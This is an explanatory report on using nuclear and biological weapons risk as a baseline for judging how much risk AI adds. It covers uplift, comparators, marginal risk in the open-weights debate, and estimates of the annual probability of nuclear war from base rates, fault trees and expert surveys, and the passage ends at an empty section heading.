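# Using nuclear and biological weapons risk as a baseline for judging how much AI adds

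## What added risk means and what AI is compared with

Nuclear and biological weapons are the two kinds of weapon most able to kill millions of people, and the danger from both predates modern artificial intelligence (AI). In recent years, AI companies and governments have begun to test whether AI models could help someone make or use these weapons. If a model does help with some weapons-related task, officials and company executives still have to ask how much more dangerous that makes the world. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That finding concerns what novices can do with help, not how likely a biological attack was beforehand or how much a few more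 capable novices would change that likelihood.

Making a nuclear weapon requires fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Together they had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 (Sobhan, *New START*, 2026).

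A biological weapon is a germ or toxin that someone spreads on purpose to cause disease. If the germ passes from person to person, the disease can spread far beyond where it was released, and a laboratory accident can start the same kind of epidemic. *Proliferation* is the spread of weapons, or of the ability to make them, to more states or groups.

There is no agreed size at which an event becomes a *catastrophe*. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example. According to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, the UK's National Risk Register applies the word to any event with more than 1,000 deaths. The first figure is more than a thousand times the second, so a probability of "catastrophe" means little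 unless it comes with a number of deaths and a period of time.

### Baseline risk, uplift and added risk

*Baseline risk* is the probability and scale of a catastrophe in a stated period if the AI capability in question did not exist. *Added risk*, which much of the literature calls marginal risk, is the risk with the capability minus the baseline. *Uplift*, a narrower term, is how much access to AI improves a person's performance on a task. The *comparator* is what an analyst compares AI with, such as internet search alone.

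The size of an uplift can be a poor guide to how much risk it adds. A model may double a student's score on a biology test and add almost nothing to the risk of an epidemic, if attackers were never held back by a lack of the knowledge tested, or if hardly anyone wants to attack. But a small uplift on the one step that has always stopped attackers could add a great deal of risk.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a method in which analysts write down a scenario, estimate each of its parameters for a world without language models, and then estimate them again with the models included. For the world without AI, they use base rates (how often events of that kind have happened) and case histories. Nuclear war and epidemics can happen without AI, so analysts can draw on decades of records for this baseline. The method is harder to apply to AI escaping human control,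 because that scenario has no version without AI.

In symbols, let $p_0$ be the probability of a given catastrophe in a year without the AI capability, $p_1$ the probability with it, and $H$ the harm if the catastrophe happens. Then

$$\text{added expected harm} = (p_1 - p_0)\times H .$$

*CENTRY* (2026), a proposed model for monitoring AI risk, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a specified time horizon. The formula for added risk therefore subtracts the expected harm without AI from the expected harm with it.

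If AI raises the annual risk of an event from 0.3% to 1.5%, figures from a survey of specialists about human-caused epidemics, the risk grows fivefold and AI adds 1.2 percentage points. A fivefold rise from 0.01% to 0.05% adds only 0.04 points. If each event would kill 100,000 people, the first rise adds 1,200 expected deaths a year and the second adds 40. Even a hundredfold rise from 0.01% would add only 0.99 points, less than the fivefold rise from 0.3%.

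*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the same point with a more familiar example: a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would kill far more people than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. The choice between ratio and difference can therefore determine where money goes. Suppose a government can fund only one new safeguard. One AI capability has multiplied a 0.01% risk by ten, and another has raised a 0.3% risk by half. The first increase is larger as a ratio, but it adds 0.09 percentage points, while the second adds 0.15. If the two events would do equal harm, the safeguard should go to the second risk. If the rarer event would kill ten times as many people, it should go to the first.

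Ratios are still worth having, because they are often what an analyst can get. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, observe that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, since a relative comparison can be meaningful even when nobody knows the absolute probabilities. That is true of the ratio and not of the difference. Write $r$ for the factor by which AI multiplies the probability of the catastrophe, and the formula becomes

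$$\text{added expected harm} = (r-1)\times p_0 \times H .$$

If the baseline $p_0$ is ten times too high, the added risk comes out ten times too high, however carefully $r$ was estimated. Calculating the added risk requires first estimating the chance of nuclear war or of a deliberate epidemic, and those estimates are much less reliable than a test score.

The size of an added risk also depends on the period it covers. At a constant 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one event in ten years is about 3%, and at 1.5% a year it is about 14%. The same increase can correctly be reported as 1.2 percentage points a year or about 11 percentage points over a decade.

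Real catastrophes also come in different sizes. The analyst then divides them into classes of severity that do not overlap, and adds up the classes:

$$\text{added expected harm} = \sum_i (p_{1,i} - p_{0,i})\times H_i .$$

The numbers below are invented to show how the sum behaves.

| Deaths if it happens | Yearly chance without AI | Yearly chance with AI | Added expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
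| 10,000 | 1% | 1.5% | 50 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 0.12% | 200 |
| 100 million | 0.001% | 0.002% | 1,000 |

Four fifths of the 1,250 total comes from the bottom row, where the added probability is one in 100,000 and the history of weapons has no example to check it against. Expected harm is most sensitive to the entries that people know least about, so two careful analysts who agree on the upper rows can still differ tenfold in their totals. If AI makes an attack worse without making it more likely, the table shows this as probability moving from an upper row to a lower one.

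### Choosing the comparator

So far "without AI" has meant a single situation, but it could mean several. In another example with invented numbers, 40 out of 100 novices complete a difficult task with the help of a new model.

| What the comparison group has | Successes in 100 | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and memory | 5 | 35 points |
| Internet search | 20 | 20 points |
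| Models already released | 35 | 5 points |

All three uplift figures are correct, so a critic of the company could truthfully quote 35 points while its press office quotes 5.

Comparing a model with no tools overstates how much the model adds, because few people who might plan an attack lack a search engine. Uplift studies of biological and cyber risks typically compare a model's output, explicitly or implicitly, with what people can find online, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Internet search is a good stand-in for the world before chatbots, but this comparison has become harder to set up now that search engines put AI-written answers above their results. Comparing a new model with those already released shows what this one release changes. Williams and colleagues list other baselines, including human performance on the task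 and the company's previous model.

Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters (the "weights") of an *open-weight model*. The developer cannot recall it or monitor its use, and users can remove its safeguards by further training, so it stays in the comparator permanently. A company can withdraw or restrict a closed model, which people reach only through the company's own service, and this lowers the comparator again. If a capable open-weight model is already in circulation, a closed model's refusal does little to hinder an attacker with the hardware and skill to run the open one. If the only models with the capability are behind working safeguards, the first open release changes what attackers can do, even though it scores no higher on tests than the existing models.

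*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reserves the most intensive checks for open releases that exceed the best closed models, and treats a release that only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities as adding little risk. It also cautions that a comparison made at release can become outdated even if the developer does nothing, because users keep modifying open models.

### The marginal-risk framework of 2024

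The term "marginal risk" entered AI policy largely through the argument over open weights. In early 2024, some researchers warned that published weights would help people make bioweapons, run scams and spread disinformation, while others pointed out that much of the feared material was already on the internet. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) thought the two camps were answering different questions. They defined marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk of intentional misuse compared with closed models or existing technologies such as web search, and they borrowed a procedure from computer security to assess it.

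The analyst first names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The analyst then describes the risk that already exists without open models and the defences already in place against it, and only after that asks for evidence that open models add to the risk. Finally, the analyst considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

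Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published misuse analyses against this list and found six incomplete. The one on biosecurity gave no account of the existing risk and no evidence of marginal risk. They noted that an incomplete analysis may still be correct, but cannot by itself show that open models had made society less safe. People who cite the paper as a finding of low risk tend to overlook that such an analysis cannot rule this out either. In their own trials of the list, they judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, where incidents were already on record and there was no easy defence.

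They also noted that the procedure does not weigh risks against the benefits of release and covers only threats that somebody has already thought of.

The US government took up the idea within months. An executive order had asked for a report on models with widely available weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, delivered it in 2024. The report's *Background* chapter counts a risk as marginal only if it meets all three of its conditions. The risk must be greater for open models than for closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models. It must also come from future releases and add to the risk from open models already in circulation. The *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* chapter advised the government not to restrict the wide availability of weights.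 According to the Benton Institute's summary, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA instead wanted continued monitoring, including of how long open models take to catch up with closed ones.

NTIA's conditions suit the question it had to answer, whether open models deserve stricter rules than closed ones, but they are a poor guide to how much risk AI adds in total. If open and closed models both made an epidemic more likely by the same amount, none of that increase would count under NTIA's conditions. NTIA partly recognized this problem, warning that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. It also acknowledged that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model's weights may arrive only after their release.

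The NTIA report describes the models of 2024, so its recommendation is not a judgment on current ones. But the gap in the evidence remains. Most evaluations of open-weight models still do not systematically compare them with existing tools and closed models, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* of November 2026.

### Small steps that add up

Suppose each new model raises the yearly risk of some catastrophe by 15% over the previous model. If the baseline risk is 0.3%, then after twelve releases it is 1.6%, or 5.35 times the baseline. The largest single increase is about 0.2 percentage points, so a company that compares each model only with the previous one, and accepts any increase under 0.25 percentage points, will approve all twelve.

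The main objection to marginal risk as companies often use it is that the baseline can drift. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that AI developers are inconsistent about which one they mean. The Frontier Model Forum calls the resulting drift "risk creep".

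Other industries make similar comparisons without total risk drifting upward. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites a principle of European transport regulation under which a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. A new train usually replaces an old one, so the total does not rise, whereas a new AI model is added to those already in use. The transport principle also forbids any increase in risk, while AI companies tend to ask only whether the increase is small.

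Including competitors' models in the baseline creates further problems. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) had safety frameworks that considered risk relative to other firms' models. A company might therefore weaken its safeguards after a rival released an equally capable model with weaker ones. The argument for doing so is that one company's safeguards protect nobody if people can use the rival's model instead. Williams and colleagues reply that a company can rarely verify a rival's capabilities or safeguards, that some risks grow with the number of people using unsafe models, and that people can do more damage with two models that have different strengths than with either alone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* adds that if each company counts its competitors' expected models in the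 baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* attacks the concept of marginal risk, and the discussion under it includes an example in which three developers are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%, and removing any one developer lowers it only to 96%. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that it adds 3.2 percentage points of risk. Those contributions total 9.6 points, which leaves almost 90 points that no developer has to account for. Each subtraction is correct, but the results don't add up to the total risk because any one developer is enough to cause the disaster.

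The usual remedy is to fix the baseline at a particular date. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic used a 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, before counting safeguards. Measured against a fixed date, the twelve increases of 15% amount to a fivefold rise. The Forum warns that a company may fall behind others if it keeps a fixed standard and they don't, and that the world's threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

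A baseline can account for changing threats fairly simply if it includes everything else that has changed and leaves out only the AI capability. The loss of New START may well have made nuclear war more likely in 2026 than in 2023, so comparing total risk across those years would wrongly attribute the treaty's effect to AI. The right baseline for 2026 is the world of 2026, with its expired treaty and current leaders, but without the AI capability. Nobody can observe that world, and it gets harder to imitate in an experiment each year because volunteers with no experience of AI are becoming scarce. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week.

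The competitive difficulty is a real consideration when a company decides what to do about a risk, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is. A company deciding whether to hold back one model can reasonably ask what attackers could get elsewhere. A health ministry deciding how much to spend on defence against epidemics needs to know the whole increase in risk since AI models became useful to attackers, whoever caused it. An honest assessment would report both comparisons.

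### Three routes from AI to added risk

AI could raise the risk from nuclear and biological weapons by helping more people get them, by making them more harmful, or by changing how those who already have them decide whether to use them. Evidence about one of these routes is of almost no use in judging the others.

Companies' tests mostly address the risk that AI will enable more actors to acquire weapons. NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter describes this as lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use such weapons. This raises the probability in the formula, because more people could succeed if they tried. The baseline is the number of people who want to attack but currently cannot, so estimating it means studying terrorists and hostile states as much as AI. The baseline also differs between nuclear and biological weapons, because a model's advice does not supply fissile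 material, while an attacker who already has a germ can grow more of it.

AI might help experts who can already do harm, such as trained scientists or state laboratories, build worse weapons. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes helping people of low and moderate skill with known chemical weapons from helping highly skilled people with novel biological weapons. Helping experts might barely change the probability of an attack while making it more severe, and a trial with novices would not detect that effect. Few people have the relevant skill, so trials that could detect it are small and hard to arrange.

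AI can raise the risk of nuclear war by changing decisions about existing arsenals, even if no one builds or acquires a new weapon. SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are already on ballistic missiles at high alert. The risk rises if AI gives a commander a false warning, shortens the time for a decision, or persuades one government that it could destroy another's missiles first. *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*, published by The News, says AI's role in nuclear command is believed to be limited so far to support work such as maintenance and monitoring. The baseline for this kind of risk is the judgement of a few leaders under pressure, which was never fully reliable. Matt Korda, a researcher with SIPRI, said at the launch of its yearbook that one can no longer assume leaders in some nuclear-armed states will receive accurate data or act rationally in a crisis.

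The difference $p_1 - p_0$ can also be negative. The biological skill that might help an attacker also speeds up drug discovery, and AI could help health services notice an outbreak earlier or help analysts tell a real missile launch from a sensor fault. Kapoor and colleagues account for this by asking how defences would adapt, and give the example of language models that help a tool find more software bugs before attackers do. Biological defence is slower than software defence because a new vaccine must be tested and manufactured, while a patch can go out overnight, so attackers may benefit from AI years before defenders do. An estimate that counts only how AI helps attackers is best read as an upper limit on the risk AI adds by that route.

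## Estimating the chance of nuclear war

Nobody knows the baseline probability of nuclear war, the $p_0$ in the formula for added risk. Analysts estimate it by counting past events, by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that could lead to a war, or by asking specialists and practised forecasters. Their estimates range from under 0.01% a year to over 2%. They differ partly because they are for different events. Some cover any use of a nuclear weapon in war, some a full-scale war between the United States and Russia, and some only wars that kill at least 10 million people.

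### The record since 1945

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, a run of 81 years. Dividing zero events by 81 years gives a probability of zero, which would mean that nuclear war cannot happen. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, avoids this. The analyst treats every annual probability between 0% and 100% as equally likely at the outset and then updates on the record. After $k$ events in $n$ years, the estimate for the next year is

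$$\hat p = \frac{k+1}{n+2} = \frac{0+1}{81+2} \approx 1.2\% .$$

A second calculation gives an upper bound on the annual probability of nuclear use. If that probability is $p$, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use is $(1-p)^{81}$. This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 3.6%, so at any higher annual risk the actual record would have been surprising. The usual shortcut, the rule of three, divides three by the number of years and gives 3.7%.

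Both figures are less objective than they look. Counting the war of 1945 as one event in 82 years doubles the Laplace estimate to 2.4%, although Japan could not have been deterred by weapons it did not know existed. Starting the count in 1955, when both superpowers had thousands of warheads, gives 1.4%. The Laplace estimate also starts by treating a 90% annual risk as just as plausible as a 1% risk, which few people would accept. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, puts more of the initial weight near 0% and 100% and lowers the estimate to 0.6%.

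The record also does little to separate low risks from moderate ones.

| Yearly probability of nuclear use | Chance of 81 years without it |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 96% |
| 0.25% | 82% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 3.7% | 5% |

A record this long without nuclear use is only about twice as likely if the annual risk is 0.05% as it is if the risk is 1%, though the second risk is twenty times the first. An analyst who initially gave those two values equal odds would end up about 68% confident in the lower one. The rule-of-three upper limit would fall to 0.05% a year only after 6,000 years without nuclear use.

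Both calculations also treat the years as equally dangerous. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, suggests in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk since 1955, but only about 0.13% of the time. If most of the danger comes in a few crises, the record is closer to a few trials than to 81.

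The historical record is also subject to survivorship bias. A war that destroyed civilization would leave nobody to calculate a base rate, so anyone who looks back will find no such war, whether the annual risk was 0.01% or 2%. If a single weapon had been used on a battlefield, people would have survived to record it. The absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 is therefore reasonable evidence about the risk of limited nuclear use, but much poorer evidence about the risk of the largest wars, which account for most of the expected harm.

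### Multiplying the steps

Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. Every toss so far has come up tails, but in 1962 the coin teetered on its edge, and an analyst who records only "tails" loses that information. His example is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal crash until July 2000, when a tyre burst and ruptured a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire and brought the aircraft down. Concorde tyres had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of those on ordinary airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. Engineers could have seen the danger before the crash by looking at how often tyres failed and how often those failures pierced a tank.

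Applied to nuclear war, this approach produces a *risk chain*: the analyst estimates how often the first step happens and multiplies by the probability of each later step, given the one before. In 2008 Hellman did this for a single route, a crisis that escalates like the one over Cuba. He put the rate of events that could set off a crisis at 6% a year and the chance that such an event grows into a major crisis at one third. He gave a range of 10% to 50% for a major crisis leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for that first use leading to full-scale war:

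$$0.06\times 0.33\times(0.1\text{ to }0.5)\times(0.1\text{ to }0.5)\approx 0.02\%\text{ to }0.5\%\text{ a year}.$$

Hellman called this estimate a lower bound because it left out every other route to war. He calculated that living with even this partial risk was as dangerous as living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants. In the later chapter he put the overall risk at around 1% a year. At that rate, a child born today would have a less than even chance of living to 85 without a nuclear war.

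The first two numbers in the chain come from the historical record of about three potential crises and one actual crisis in 50 years. The last two can't be estimated that way, because no crisis between nuclear-armed states has led to nuclear use. For those, Hellman drew on studies of the Cuban crisis and the recollections of people who took part, including President Kennedy, who later put the odds of war between one in three and even. Those people had been frightened, with good reason, and nobody can check their impressions. The last two numbers account for all of the 25-fold spread in Hellman's result.

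*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models a different route to nuclear war in much more detail. In an *inadvertent* war, a state wrongly concludes that it is under nuclear attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. The paper uses a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts from the disaster and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it.

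The model follows the American warning system, and Barrett and colleagues assume that the Russian system works in roughly the same way. It has these steps:

1. A satellite or radar picks up something that resembles a missile launch, and operators confer to check it. From 1977 to 1983 this happened between 43 and 255 times a year in the United States.
2. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm the signal, officers call a more serious conference. There were none in four of those seven years and two in each of the other three.
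3. If the officers are still highly confident that the attack is real, they brief the president, who may have anything from half an hour to almost no time to decide.
4. The president either launches or waits.

During a crisis, a first-level alarm that nobody resolves in time can also reach the president. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the yearly chance of a US-Russian crisis is between 0% and 6%, most likely 2%, and that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days. Under these assumptions, the two countries are in crisis about 0.16% of the time. The tree also includes another kind of false alarm, in which one country mistakes a nuclear terrorist attack for an attack by the other.

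The mathematics multiplies along each branch of the tree and adds up the branches. If $\lambda_i$ is the yearly rate of one kind of false alarm and $p_{ij}$ is the probability of each further condition that must hold before it causes a war, then

$$\lambda=\sum_i\lambda_i\prod_j p_{ij},\qquad P(\text{war within }t\text{ years})=1-e^{-\lambda t}.$$

For two of these conditions, Barrett and colleagues counted effectively no past cases: officers taking a false alarm all the way to the president, and the president then launching. The first count is debatable, since a Norwegian research rocket reportedly set off an alarm in 1995 that reached Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin. They estimated both probabilities with the reasoning behind Laplace's rule. After $n$ occasions on which the event could have happened and did not, its probability has the distribution

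$$f(p)=(n+1)(1-p)^n ,$$

with an average of $1/(n+2)$. After ten such occasions the average is one in twelve, and with none at all it is one half. The rarer the situation, the more the answer depends on the formula's starting assumption.

A computer then drew 10,000 sets of values from the ranges for all the inputs. The median probability of inadvertent war was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%, with 90% of results between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders would never believe a false alarm outside a crisis, the median drops to 0.3% and the range becomes 0.001% to 5%. The 7% figure is hard to believe, because at that rate the chance of getting through four decades without such a war would be only about 5%.

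Barrett and colleagues warn that some of their inputs are probably too high, but also that their tree omits many kinds of failure, which lowers the total. They advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values. A statistical artifact in the model supports this advice. If there are fewer false alarms, leaders have dismissed fewer in the past, so the formula assigns a higher probability of escalation to the next one. Cutting the number of false alarms therefore lowers the estimated risk by less than one would expect.

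The comparisons between policies are more useful. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to decide, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. If both lowered their alert levels half the time, it would fall to 0.5%. An error in an input such as the overall rate of false alarms affects the estimates before and after a policy change similarly, so the proportional reduction can be roughly right even when the estimates themselves are far off.

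*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out to cover every route to nuclear war and identifies 14. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which published the work, a state starts a nuclear war on purpose in six of them and believes it is retaliating in the other eight. In the model, each state has an inclination to use nuclear weapons, which rises and falls with events, and a threshold that the inclination must cross. Tension or a false alarm raises the inclination, while a cautious leader or a strong norm against nuclear use raises the threshold. The probability of war at a given moment is the probability that the inclination exceeds the threshold.

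Baum and colleagues compiled 60 historical incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but declined to calculate a probability from them. That would have required judging how close each incident came to war, and historians disagree. In 1962, for example, American ships harassed a Soviet submarine that was carrying a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the weapon and another officer talked him out of it. Hellman considers 25% a reasonable estimate of the chance of nuclear use in that episode. Baum and colleagues cite another account in which the submarine was never close to firing. Disagreement about this one incident can therefore change a risk estimate several-fold, and the other incidents on the list are disputed too.

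### Asking experts and forecasters

If the later steps of a chain depend on judgement anyway, an analyst can ask for that judgement directly through *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for collecting probability estimates from specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network ran the largest such exercise on nuclear war, reported in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024). They surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. Participants spent a median of nine hours on two surveys between March and August 2024 and had to explain their numbers in writing.

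The main question was how likely it is that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. A separate sample of 401 members of the American public gave a median of 10%. To turn a probability $P$ over $T$ years into a constant annual rate, one uses

$$p = 1-(1-P)^{1/T}.$$

Over roughly 20 years, the experts' median becomes about 0.25% a year and the superforecasters' about 0.05%.

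Estimates varied widely within each group. The middle half of the experts' estimates ran from 1% to 18.5% (0.05% to 1% a year), and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15% to 2.3%. Participants with high estimates pointed to wars and tensions involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control. Those with low estimates stressed deterrence and the fact that no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and some thought that only an extensive attack on major cities could kill 10 million people.

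The superforecasters have a track record, but most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions that resolved within one to six months. The experts know the subject better, but people who expect nuclear war may be more likely to study it for a living. Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few were from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. A third of participants gave at least one set of answers that contradicted itself or their written reasoning, but these made up under 5% of all answers, and Williams and colleagues left them out of the analysis.

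Participants also estimated the chance of various events by 2030, and how learning that each had occurred would change their forecast of a nuclear catastrophe. These are medians:

| Event by 2030 | Chance, experts | Risk multiplied by | Chance, superforecasters | Risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting between Russia and the US, over 500 deaths in a year | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Fighting between Russia and another NATO member, over 500 deaths in a year | 10% | 3 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
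| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan, over 500 deaths in a year | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 |

Multiplying an event's chance by its risk multiplier gives the share of the total risk that comes from futures in which the event happens. The experts' figures give 5% × 3.1, or about 16%, for a Russian-American war and 25% × 2.3, or about 58%, for an invasion of Taiwan. An expert who held exactly these median views and learned that China would not invade by 2030 should lower a 5% forecast to about 2.8%. These figures are rough because the medians come from different people and only 36 experts gave usable answers about how an invasion of Taiwan would affect the risk. The multipliers also don't measure cause and effect, because an invasion would reveal how willing China's leaders were to take risks,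 and participants were free to count that.

The median forecast would not have changed after many of the events that specialists argue about, such as an American promise never to use nuclear weapons first, a North Korean nuclear test or summits between rival states. Roughly 15% of participants would have lowered their forecast after an accidental nuclear explosion, because they thought it might frighten governments into acting.

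Williams and colleagues asked only about the causal effects of policies. The median expert thought that a secure crisis communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would reduce the risk by 25%, and that having every such state review its systems for ways a launch could happen by mistake would reduce it by 20%. Superforecasters put the reductions at 15% and 10%. The other four policies were ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests, a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, an end to the American president's sole authority to order nuclear use, and an agreement on AI in nuclear command. The median expert thought that all six policies together would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster thought they would reduce it by 42%. Few expected all six to be put in place. Experts gave the communications network, their favourite, a 15% chance of being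 set up.

Under the agreement on AI, the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom would develop a shared way of assessing AI in their nuclear command systems and suspend the high-risk uses. The median expert thought this would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 20%, and the median superforecaster thought 7%. So participants had already included some danger from AI in their totals, and the 5% can't serve as a baseline without AI. Lowering it by 20% gives about 4%, which would still include any effect of AI outside those five countries' command systems.

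The forecasts also predate the expiry of New START and the 2026 Iran war, which is relevant to at least one row of the table. A later article version reports the same medians of 5% and 1%, according to *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a seminar notice from Harvard's Belfer Center.

### Disagreement inside a crisis

A global forecast up to 2045 combines the chance of a crisis with the chance that the crisis goes nuclear. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports a pilot study of the second chance alone. Its researchers held three workshops in 2024 for 36 nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters, with a few psychologists and scientists. Participants in each workshop considered four imaginary crises set in 2029, between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China, that each began with 25 deaths.

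Participants estimated the chance that the crisis would pass a series of thresholds: 100 more deaths, an alert of the adversary's nuclear forces, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear strike on an American state. They could also allow for the crisis skipping a threshold. The researchers then multiplied the probabilities along each path.

For one of the China crises, the resulting estimates of the chance of a strike on an American state differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis were replayed once a second, a strike would come after 11 seconds on average by one participant's estimate, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. Much of this gap comes from multiplying the probabilities of the five steps. Someone who gives each step a 10% chance gets one in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1%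 gets one in 10 billion, so a tenfold difference on each step becomes a 100,000-fold difference in the result. The Carnegie researchers accept that there is probably no real difference between some of the smallest estimates, since a person who gets one in 10 billion means only that a strike won't happen.

Participants' disagreement about the paths to war makes the spread in their estimates harder to dismiss. On average, their estimates implied a 70% to 75% chance that an all-out war would come about by the path they thought most likely, out of 16 possible paths. Yet for every crisis, they chose at least five different paths as the most likely. One participant was virtually certain that a particular North Korean crisis could reach the United States only by jumping straight to a strike, while another was certain that it would pass through every threshold in turn. They can't both be right, and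 neither had much reason for such confidence. Specialists' backgrounds made no difference to how likely they thought escalation was.

Participants agreed more about where prevention might help. Their figures implied that if the adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40% to 45% chance it would do so before the extra 100 people had died. The researchers concluded that governments should pay more attention to preventing early alerts, which have happened several times and are easier to study than nuclear use.

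Hellman's range of 10% to 50% for the chance that a major crisis leads to nuclear use is narrow compared with these results. It is defensible for a crisis as severe as the one in 1962, but informed people disagree far more than it suggests about crises in general. Governments still use such guesses. The Carnegie researchers cite a report by the journalist Bob Woodward that, in autumn 2022, American intelligence agencies saw a 50% chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled its troops in Kherson. This reported fear led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow against nuclear use.

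### How an old forecast turned out

Most surveys about nuclear war cannot yet be checked against outcomes because the periods they cover have not ended. In 1997, eleven nuclear experts gave a median estimate of 29% for the chance of nuclear use in combat by 2047, or about 0.7% a year. In 2015, fifty national security experts gave a 5% chance of a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years.

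In 2005 Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, published *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, a survey of specialists in weapons proliferation and national security. The 79 who estimated the risk of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world gave a median of 10% for the next five years and 20% for the next ten. The ten-year figure is equivalent to 2.2% a year. The averages were higher, at 16.4% and 29.2%, as CBS News reported, because some respondents gave very high figures. Of the respondents, 79% expected that terrorists would be responsible for any attack. No nuclear attack had occurred by 2015.

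A decade without an attack does not show that the 20% estimate was wrong, since that estimate implied an 80% chance of no attack. Suppose someone in 2005 thought the true chance was equally likely to be 20% or 2%. A decade without an attack had a probability of 80% if the true chance was 20%, and 98% if it was 2%. By 2015, that person should have put a 45% probability on the 20% estimate and 55% on the 2% estimate. It would take about 14 decades in a row without an attack to make a 20% chance per decade look implausible by the usual 5% standard.

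The result is stronger evidence against the extreme answers. Anyone who had called an attack certain was wrong, and anyone who had said 90% should have lost a good deal of credibility. The respondents' other forecasts add a little evidence. Their median estimate of the chance of a major radiological attack within five years, one that would contaminate a large part of a city, was 25%, according to Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear policy. No such attack happened either. But both forecasts came from the same people at a time when fear of terrorism was high, so the two outcomes are closer to one piece of evidence than to two. Even if the forecasts were independent and both correct, the chance of seeing neither attack would have been 60%.

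A later fault tree model by Barrett and colleagues also used the Lugar answers, to set the rate of nuclear terrorism. This did little to distort the results, because terrorist attacks accounted for at most a tenth as many serious false alarms in the model as ordinary faults did. In a risk chain where terrorism mattered more, readers could mistake an old guess for data.

### What the estimates can support

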